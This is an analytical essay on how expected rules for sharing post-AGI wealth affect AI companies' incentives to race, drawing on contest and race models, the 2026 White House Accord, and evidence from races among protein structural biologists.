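# How expected rules for dividing post-AGI wealth affect the AI race today

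## How a rule for dividing future wealth changes behavior before the wealth exists

If people expect future wealth to go to whoever is in control when it arrives, they have a reason to seek control early and to accept losses and dangers they would otherwise avoid. If they expect a fixed share whatever happens, they have much less reason to hurry.

Post-AGI wealth would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that performs above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Under either definition, the owner of an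 AGI could run many copies of it in place of paid workers, and much of the money now paid in wages would become the owner's income.

An allocation rule determines who gets what share of a resource or of future wealth. Under the rule of first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. No statute allocates the gains from AGI this way, but the first company to build AGI would own the system and keep the after-tax profits, so the effect on its rivals would be much the same. This gives companies a reason to race, by moving faster or taking less care than they would if no competitor could get ahead of them.

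### A contest for 100

The standard economic model of this kind of competition is the contest Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Rivals spend effort that they cannot recover, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that puts in 30 of the 40 total units has a 75% chance of winning. *Multiple Equilibria in Tullock Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2011) adds a prize for the loser. The prize gap, W − L, is the difference between the winner's prize, W, and the loser's prize, L.

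Take two equal rivals who pay 1 for each unit of effort. A side that spends x against a rival's y can expect, on average,

L + (W − L) × x/(x + y) − x

Each side receives at least the loser's prize L whether it wins or loses, so its spending depends only on the gap between the winner's prize W and L. If a side buys x units of effort and its rival buys y, one more unit raises the side's expected winnings by (W − L) × y/(x + y)². Each side keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the price of a unit. When both sides spend the same amount, each spends (W − L)/4, a quarter of the gap.

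Suppose 100 goes to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each side spends 25 and wins half the time, so each keeps 25 on average. If both spent nothing and tossed a coin, each would keep 50 on average, but neither can safely stop spending alone, because its rival could then take the whole 100 by spending almost nothing. A side also does worse if it alone spends somewhat less or more. Against a rival who spends 25, it keeps about 19 on average by spending 10 and about 22 by spending 40.

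If the winner instead takes 60 and the loser 40, the gap is 20, each side spends 5, and each keeps 45 on average. Spending falls by four-fifths, even though the total wealth is the same and one side still wins. With an even split, neither side spends anything. In the AI race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an equal split also removes the reason to deploy early.

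These figures assume two equal rivals. If one side's effort counts three times as much as the other's, each spends 18.75 on the winner-takes-all prize instead of 25, but spending still rises and falls in proportion to the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs. With more rivals, each spends less but the total goes up. Four equal rivals together spend 75 on a prize of 100, and ten spend 90.

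The model also treats effort as pure waste, which is only partly right for AI. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, notes that society may want the extra spending in a research race because other people benefit from the discoveries. Some of what AI companies spend to get ahead produces useful products. But "effort" in an AI race can also mean skipping a safety test, which puts people outside the race at risk.

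The most important assumption is that both sides believe in the split. It must be a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to expect will be kept even when breaking it would benefit the one who made it. Suppose each rival thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will hand over the 40. The expected gap is then halfway between 20 and 100, which is 60, and each side spends 15, so the split reduces spending by only half as much as it would if both sides fully believed in it. A promise to share AGI wealth is unusually hard to believe because the winner might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and nobody could then force it to share.

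Another simplification works the other way: the model assumes that rivals value the hundredth unit of wealth as much as the first, so a guaranteed 80 units is worth no more to them than an 80 percent chance of 100. Most people and most governments would prefer the guarantee, and the preference should get stronger as the total gets larger. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a Forethought essay on how to prepare for advanced AI, uses this argument to explain why the United States should share. It says total wealth would be so large that a guaranteed 80 percent of it is far better than a gamble on all of it. If that is right, most of a sharing rule's effect on behavior comes from guaranteeing the loser a solid minimum, and the exact split above that minimum matters less.

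In laboratory experiments, people spend more than the formula predicts. In the first, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of subjects competed for $8. The formula gives $2 each, and the average was significantly higher. Of the 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, 28 found overspending, and the median excess was 72 percent. The excess grows with the number of contestants. One experiment found an excess of 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Subjects also spend more when they have larger budgets. In four-player contests where the formula gave 22.5, they spent 29.3 on average with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40. Sheremeta reads this as a sign that many subjects make mistakes, and that a larger budget leaves room for larger ones. The sums were small, so the percentages are not estimates for AI companies, but the results don't support the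 hope that real competitors will hold back more than theory predicts.

### Other ways to allocate

First possession is one rule among several. Each of the main ones leaves people with something different to gain by acting early.

- Under first possession the fastest party gets the resource, so people compete on speed.
- Under allocation by past use, or grandfathering, people receive rights in proportion to what they used or held before, which gives them a reason to use more while the count is running (unless a cut-off date stops new activity from earning a claim).
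- In an auction the right goes to the highest bidder, and money that might have gone into a race goes to the seller.
- In a lottery chance picks the holder, so speed is useless, though entering many times may not be.
- With equal or fixed shares, the parties know their portions in advance, and arriving first adds nothing to them.
- With frozen claims, nobody may make or enlarge a claim for as long as the freeze lasts.

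Allocating future wealth in proportion to past holdings may not be much milder than winner-takes-all. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labor on an uncertain future date. Each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth on that date, and a parameter, λ (lambda), sets how strongly. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount. At λ = 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more, and very high values approach winner-takes-all.

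When λ is above zero, so that shares depend on wealth, households save both for the ordinary return and for the claim on AI labor that comes with owning capital. Lending money instead of buying capital means giving up that claim, so lenders demand higher interest. The one-year interest rate starts at about 3 percent with equal shares, and at about 10 or 16 percent with proportional shares, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe. Raising λ to 4 adds only one or two points, so nearly the whole effect appears as soon as shares depend on wealth at all. No household gains from the extra saving, because they all start out equal, save equally, and end up with the shares they would have had anyway, after years of consuming less.

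The model is stylized. Its households save around 80 percent of output at first, a result that Maresca calls extreme, and they all hold the same well-informed beliefs about AI, unlike real households. Their saving also cannot make AI arrive sooner, so the model describes households competing for position relative to one another rather than racing to build AI.

### The race to build and the race to claim

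That difference matters for AGI in general because an allocation rule can affect two separate races. One is the race to build AGI, which companies and governments can run now. The other would be a later race to claim the new resources that AGI had put within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that would follow AGI. Forethought's essay estimates that the solar system could supply on the order of a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use those resources to permanently outgrow all the others without going to war.

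Whoever built AGI first would probably enter the later race for space well ahead. If first possession governs space, much of the prize for that later race therefore becomes part of the prize for building AGI first. In the example of two rivals with a 60–40 split, adding unowned resources worth 200 to the winner's share raises the gap between winning and losing from 20 to 220. Each side then spends 55, more than twice what it spent when the winner took everything and there was nothing in space to win. An agreement to share company profits would do little to offset a prize that large, but a believable rule for dividing space could slow the race to build AGI even though nobody would need the rule for years.

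MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to speed up its own development. While no one knows who will win, every party can imagine losing and so has a reason to want a guarantee for the loser. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, warns that people who expect bargaining power to settle how wealth is divided will spend the period just before AGI collecting it. This could happen if there is no agreement.

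### Do people expect prior control to count?

None of this affects anyone's behavior unless people hold the relevant expectation. Some in the AI field clearly do.

Since 2024, some people have argued that capital, including data centers and factories as well as money, will matter more after AGI. They start from the observation that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. The best people are few and hard for investors to recognize, and many care about things other than pay. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet fell far behind. AI workers would remove this obstacle, because anyone with enough computing power could copy a good one. Money would then buy results directly, while people without it would lose the income and some of the influence over employers and governments that their labor now gives them. Large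 reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and rarely from deliberate policy. Proponents therefore conclude that those who hold capital when AGI arrives will keep their advantage permanently.

The last step is the weakest. Property rights might not survive an upheaval on that scale. Voters might also change their minds about redistribution. Many people tolerate inequality because they think it rewards work or because they hope to become rich themselves, and neither reason would make much sense once human work stopped paying.

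In 2025 and 2026 the same expectation turned into a catchphrase, "escaping the permanent underclass". Jasmine Sun, a journalist who wrote about it for *The New York Times*, discussed the idea with Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (June 2026). She explained that workers would lose their leverage because the owners of capital could rent machines instead of hiring people, and class positions would be "frozen in time". Sun said the phrase is partly a joke and most people in Silicon Valley do not sincerely believe the full version. But the great majority of the AI workers, founders and investors she knew expected AI to increase inequality by default, and people in their twenties commonly said that they had to take a particular job to escape the underclass.

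This is one reporter's account of conversations in one city, with no survey behind it. Sun also thinks that people in the industry overestimate how easily other jobs will follow programming into automation. That hardly matters for the mechanism, since people act on what they believe. The account establishes only that some young engineers hurry to join AI companies because they think they will soon lose the chance to build wealth. This adds talent to the race and gives those engineers a personal stake in an early payout, which any delay for safety would postpone. The account does not show that the companies' leaders hurry for the same reason.

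### Motives other than wealth

A rule for sharing wealth can weaken the AI race only to the extent that competitors are racing for wealth, and other motives may drive much of it.

Fear of a rival is the obvious possible motive for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, summarize its supporters' argument that AGI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which an authoritarian rival could use to dominate the world permanently. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. If both hold back they get 3 each, and if both race they get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The 0 mostly represents subjection rather than lost income, so a share of the profits would not make up for it.

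Suppose each rival in the simple contest would count life under the other's dominance as a loss of 50, on top of any money. With winner-takes-all, the gap between winning and losing is 150, and each side spends 37.5. A 60–40 split reduces the gap to 70 and each side's spending to 17.5. Even an equal division of the money leaves a gap of 50, so each side still spends 12.5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong. They argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner as well and pushes the opponent to race too, and they doubt that the first AGI would allow complete domination. If they are right, some of the fear behind the race rests on a mistake, and better information could reduce it without a treaty.

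Prestige is a harder motive to remove, because companies that agree to divide the profits from AGI still can't divide the prestige of being first. In one of the experiments that Sheremeta describes, subjects played thirty rounds of a four-person contest for a prize of 120 and then entered one last contest for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent spent something on the last contest even though they knew they would get nothing back, seemingly because they wanted to win. Those who spent more on it also tended to have spent more when there was a real prize.

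Another motive for racing is the belief that one's own side would be the better steward of AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Truex describes the industry making a similar appeal to the American public: if we don't build it, someone worse will. A person who sincerely believes this is not racing for a bigger share, so promising the loser a generous share of the wealth will not slow them down. They might slow down if they came to trust the rival more, or if there were firm limits on what any winner could do with the power.

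## Models of the AI race in which the loser's share can vary

Lost income and fear of a rival's power both make it worse to lose a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) combines them in a single number. It models several teams competing to build the first true AI, and later work on AI races most often starts from this model.

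### Safety, lead and enmity

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first, so a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

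Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team receives s(1 − e) on average. Overtaking pays when

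s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to Δ/e. Above that, it would be worthwhile for the second team to cut its precautions and overtake. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can take full precautions. With a lead of 0.3, the leader takes full precautions at an enmity of 0.25, but its safety level falls to 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5 and to 0.3 at an enmity of 1.

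If two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, small leads are more common than large ones. Averaging the winner's risk over all possible leads gives a disaster risk of e − e²/3, where e is enmity. The risk is 67% at enmity 1, 42% at enmity 0.5 and 23% at enmity 0.25.

### A guaranteed share as lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Giving the loser a share of the money can also reduce it. If teams care only about money, and the winner gets W and the loser L, then the loser's payoff is L/W of the winner's. Enmity is therefore (W − L)/W, the prize gap as a fraction of the winner's prize. Putting this value into the risk formula gives the risk for any division of a total prize of 100.

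| Winner's and loser's shares | Enmity | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 1 | 67% |
| 80–20 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 67–33 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 60–40 | 0.33 | 30% |
| 57–43 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 50–50 | 0 | 0% |

Giving the loser a share discourages risk-taking because a disaster would destroy that share. A competitor that expects to receive 40 if it loses will not risk that share for a small chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to this model a Windfall Clause, which is a promise by AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits. The clause is based on the same reasoning.

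In the simple contest for 100, a 60–40 split cut spending by four-fifths. In this model it cuts the risk by a little over half, because the split also reduces what the winner would lose in a disaster from 100 to 60.

Fear of the other side's dominance does more harm in this model than in the simple contest. Suppose again that each side counts life under the other's dominance as a loss of 50. Even with an equal split, the loser's 50 in money only cancels that loss, so the loser still finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity stays at 1 and the risk at 67%. With a 60–40 split, the loser would prefer the disaster, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model.

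The effect of the loser's share also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 67% at enmity 1, 56% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.25, so lower enmity helps much less. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is 50% at enmity 1 and disappears at 0.5. When capabilities are public, more competitors also raise the risk, and five teams with enmity 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with enmity 1.

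The model does not include time. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down, watch what a rival does and respond. The model also can't be used to estimate how many months a change in the prize might add to the race or cut from it.

### Three labs and one shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff period and gives its results in months. The period begins when AI automates the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

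A lab that spends less on capability research reaches each dangerous stage later, with more safety knowledge. It also spends more months at each stage, which offsets some of the reduction in danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize of 3B for commercial leadership. The prize is half the total value of the industry, a fraction Gan calls the prize share, π. The winner therefore holds two-thirds of the total and each loser one-sixth.

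Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

When each lab chooses its own speed, they settle where

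V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls V the value of a month, meaning the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period, so a V of 1% means that a month's delay lowers that sum by 0.01. The right-hand side is the hurdle, the safety benefit a lab demands before it will accept a month's delay.

- N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is what a lab loses by being paid a month later. One lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that the same delay by all three would remove, but the lab still bears its own cost in full. It therefore demands three times the benefit, and Nr comes to 0.75%.
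- The second term, κ(N − 1)π, is the prize for speed. It grows with the advantage from a head start (κ), the number of rivals a lab can take the prize from (N − 1), and the prize share (π). It comes to 7.5%.

In the second term, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is one and a half times what the lab expects to receive, so the month is worth 2.5% of its expected payoff. Discounting raises this to 2.75%. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together, so a month's delay by all three would have to reduce the danger by three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, before any one of them would choose it.

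If a rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all arrive together and no lab's odds change. The labs then accept any delay that removes more than 0.25%, so the threshold when they race is 33 times as high.

| | Takeoff period | Compute spent on capability research | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| A head start counts half as much | 29 months | 8% | 49% |
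| Speed wins no prize | 55 months | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 69 months | 0.06% | 6% |

In the third case, a lottery awards the prize, so a head start gives no advantage. Dividing the prize equally would have the same effect, because the second term of the condition would again be zero.

A partial sharing rule falls between racing and the lottery. In the condition, κ and π appear only as a product, so halving either one lowers the hurdle to the same 4.5%. Gan calculates a catastrophe risk of 48.7% when the prize share falls from 50% to 25% and κ stays the same. Gan doesn't report how long the takeoff would last in that case, but the hurdle is the same as when a head start counts half as much, so one can infer that the takeoff would also last about 29 months.

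The winner's share of the industry's value falls from 67% to 50%, and each loser's share rises from 17% to 25%. In the model, this modest change adds about 11 months to the takeoff period and cuts the risk by about a third. It does nearly as much as the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year, which gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a risk of 47%.

### How much of this is assumption

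Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where they are judgments. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make that true. Discounting and the neglect of shared danger explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, and the prize for speed accounts for whatever remains. The model therefore shows how strong the prize motive would have to be for labs to race that fast despite such a danger, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that they are racing for a prize.

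The share of the extra risk attributed to the prize also depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer wins the prize and nothing else changes, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each lab must first count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33% while the contest continues. Ending the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the difference.

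The effects of the two causes multiply, so neither figure is the true share. The 91% is the better guide if governments or companies adopt a sharing rule on its own, but the 39% would be better if liability law already held labs responsible for the danger they create.

The case for sharing is weaker if the danger is lower. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, removing the prize first closes 69% of the difference, and removing it second closes 20%. Below about 12%, the prize plays no role because discounting and the neglect of shared danger are enough to make labs race as fast as Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%. These estimates are of overall risk, and the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher, but a reader who believes them has little reason to expect the large effects in the table.

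The longest delays are hard to take literally, because a lab that spends 0.33% of its computing power on capability research has almost stopped doing it. The model allows this only because a lab's payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff. Delay also helps only because safety research keeps making progress. If it made none, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure to risk, and labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

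The direction of the result depends less on the model's inputs than its size does. Gan varied the length of the takeoff, the growth of computing power and several other inputs. In every case except the 25% danger level, removing the prize for speed as the first step closed more than four-fifths of the difference in risk.

### The White House Accord and other partial remedies

President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it asks companies for four layers of safety controls: monitoring of their models for dangerous abilities, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory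 requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves speed to each lab, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3%. The audits might still lead labs to do more safety research. Gan estimates that if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond to the reduced danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. In the same model, halving the prize share lowers the risk slightly more, without any increase in safety research.

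A promise by one lab to slow down achieves little. If it cuts its capability research to the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. A voluntary joint pledge to follow the rule would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

A sharing rule that shrinks the prize gives every lab less reason to race, but it could also make restraint by one lab less effective. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2)B, where N is the number of labs and B is the value of an ordinary business. With three labs, the threshold is 3B, which is exactly the size of Gan's prize. If a sharing rule reduced the prize to B, the condition implies that the other two labs would speed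 up a little when one slowed down.

Sharing the technology works better in the model than sharing the proceeds. If every lab immediately published everything it discovered, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's AI and increase the danger. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. However, Gan notes that foreign rivals could also read what the labs published.

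### Safety budgets and the number of firms

Gan holds safety spending fixed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger part of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

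When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about what a firm can achieve by committing to safety first. In their model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers teach, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety and less speed leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, competitors respond much less. The strength of this response determines whether a promise has to bind the whole industry to do much good. Neither model contains evidence about how real companies respond.

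The number of firms also changes what a government should do about resources such as computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Limiting chips could therefore backfire when there are only a few firms, because those firms may put part of any extra resources into safety.

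### Rivals that can watch and respond

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down until safety research catches up, and the leaders of several rivals voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In the model, two firms can change speed at any time, up to a top speed of 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own progress and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. Once the leading firm's AI is ahead of the safety research, disaster can occur at a constant rate λ (lambda), which represents the danger of racing. The outcome depends on the value of λ.

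- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, because either could do better by racing.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and slowing down are both stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

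In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger, at 0.9, lies between them. If its rival always races, racing is worth 0.3448 to a firm slightly in the lead, and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396. The firm therefore races for a gain of 1.5%, though both firms would prefer that neither raced.

Unlike lowering enmity, lowering β, the harm from a rival's progress, speeds up the race. When rivals harm each other less, advancing quickly together is more profitable, so both have less reason to hold back. If the danger is constant once AI is ahead of safety research, a lower β raises the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged.

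Profit sharing would work differently, because it also reduces what a firm gains from its own lead. Suppose each firm in the example gave a tenth of its profit to the other. When the two are almost level, a firm's gain from its own progress would fall from 2 to 1.7, because it would keep nine-tenths of that gain and bear a tenth of the harm to its rival. The profit growth from advancing together would not change, so the first cutoff would stay at 0.5, but the second would fall from 1 to 0.85. At a danger of 0.9, constant racing would no longer be stable. This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, not a result they prove. If it holds, a small transfer could move firms out of a race that neither wants when the danger is already close to the cutoff.

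Firms in this model can sustain a slowdown by threatening to race forever if the other firm breaks it. They don't need a court to enforce the threat, but each must be able to see what the other is doing. If firms build models in secret and reveal them only on release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range the slowdown may survive only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model move once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to punish cheating.

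The threat to race also works only if the rival can still compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, so being ahead never makes a firm faster. If AI sped up its own development, the first firm to break an agreement might soon have a decisive strategic advantage, and the rival's threat to race would no longer deter it.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide how far to take AI before stopping. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals do. If firms cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the others to stop first.

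### Whether more danger slows the race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more willing to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that greater danger does not affect when players deploy. A catastrophe would harm both players equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Non-fatal accidents would not stop such a race either, because the winner would still take everything.

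The two models differ on what a player gains by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm makes the world safer by pausing, because the danger depends on the most advanced AI. In *Strategic Preemption*, the rival is about to deploy anyway, so waiting gives up the prize without reducing the danger. The first model fits a leader with some margin over its rivals, and the second fits two rivals who are equally close to deploying. In the second case, only a change in the payoffs will help, not warnings about the danger. *Strategic Preemption* proposes sharing the prize and making the developer pay for the harm it causes.

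### How large the compensation has to be

In most of these models, an equal split is best because moving faster only adds danger or waste. Economists had already studied how much a loser should receive when a race also produces useful discoveries.

This idea goes back to Dale Mortensen's 1982 article, *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games*. Its general point, as the economist Rasmusen summarizes it, is that when one person's actions change the opportunities open to others, an efficient outcome usually requires a tax or subsidy on those actions. The rule economists associate with Mortensen gives whoever brings about an event the whole surplus, meaning what is left once the others have as much as they would have had without the event. In a race, the winner would compensate the losers for what they lost through its victory and keep the rest.

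*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) finds that effort in one kind of research race is efficient if the payment to each loser equals the fall in value of its existing technology. If a firm's technology is worth 30 to it now and would be worth 10 after a rival's discovery, the right payment is 20. The size of the winner's prize doesn't affect this condition, provided the winner does at least as well as the losers. Extra competitors worsen the inefficiency caused by a wrong payment but create none if the payment is right. Doraszelski (2008) finds more generally that suitable rewards to the firms in a research race can always produce the amount of effort a planner would choose, whether the firms would otherwise do too much or too little.

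For AI, this makes compensation look more affordable than an equal split, because a winner could keep most of a very large gain even after fully compensating its rivals. But the result covers only the harm that competitors do to each other by winning. It doesn't cover a catastrophe, which would also harm people outside the race, whom payments between companies wouldn't reach. Even with no prize for speed, the labs in Gan's figures still finish 14 months sooner than under the common rule, at twice the risk.

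## Races for scientific credit and a laboratory race game

Models of AI races assume that competitors hurry, or take fewer precautions, when a rival might finish first. There are no past AGI races to test this assumption, but scientists often race to publish the same discovery, and economists have measured in one field how much they hurry and how much worse their work becomes. A laboratory game from July 2026 also provides evidence on how players respond to each other during a race.

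### How a public archive reveals races

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Other scientists use these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs. Most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography, in which they grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. A project can take years, and teams tend to keep their progress secret because a rival could easily copy the result.

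Scientific races are usually hard to study because a losing team may drop its project without publishing anything. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, has records of losing teams because journals require biologists to upload a structure before they publish it. The archive groups closely related proteins and keeps each upload hidden until publication, or for a year if no paper appears. If a team uploaded a structure while a rival's version in the same group was still hidden, the two must have been working at the same time without seeing each other's results. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

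In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded a structure on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded almost the same one a week later. Irvine's became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over the next five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

The archive also scores the quality of each structure. Software checks how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data that the team set aside for testing, and how many of the protein's bond angles are unrealistic. Authors can't inflate these scores, which don't depend on how important the protein is. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, combined the three scores into a single index.

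### Promising structures, hurried work

To test whether competition lowers quality, Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. They used facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

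About 10 percent of the promising structures were in a race, compared with 6 percent of the unpromising ones. Teams normally took about 1.8 years to get from X-ray data to an upload, but they finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner. Those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of the quality ranking to the bottom quarter.

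In Hill and Stein's model, a bigger prize makes teams hurry only because it attracts rivals. If the competition stayed the same, a bigger prize would not make a team hurry, because the team would also lose more by doing poor work. The model also predicts that teams would take longer if the first and second to finish received more equal credit. The archive can't be used to test that prediction directly, because it only allows comparisons between different proteins, not of the same protein under two rules for sharing credit.

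Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for molecule size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent. A stronger test uses structural-genomics groups, which public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health have paid to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams, so they have less to gain from being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures should still fall as steeply as other teams' does when proteins are more promising.

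Structural-genomics groups and other teams did equally good work on the least promising proteins, but as proteins became more promising, quality fell less steeply for the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute a drop of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, more than half of the original 0.7. They consider this a cautious estimate because structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. The estimate assumes that promising proteins are harder to the same degree for both kinds of team, which is uncertain because structural-genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins.

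Structural-genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner than the other teams on average, mainly because they seldom wrote a paper. Fast work was therefore not always poor. But these groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while the other teams spent less time on the promising ones.

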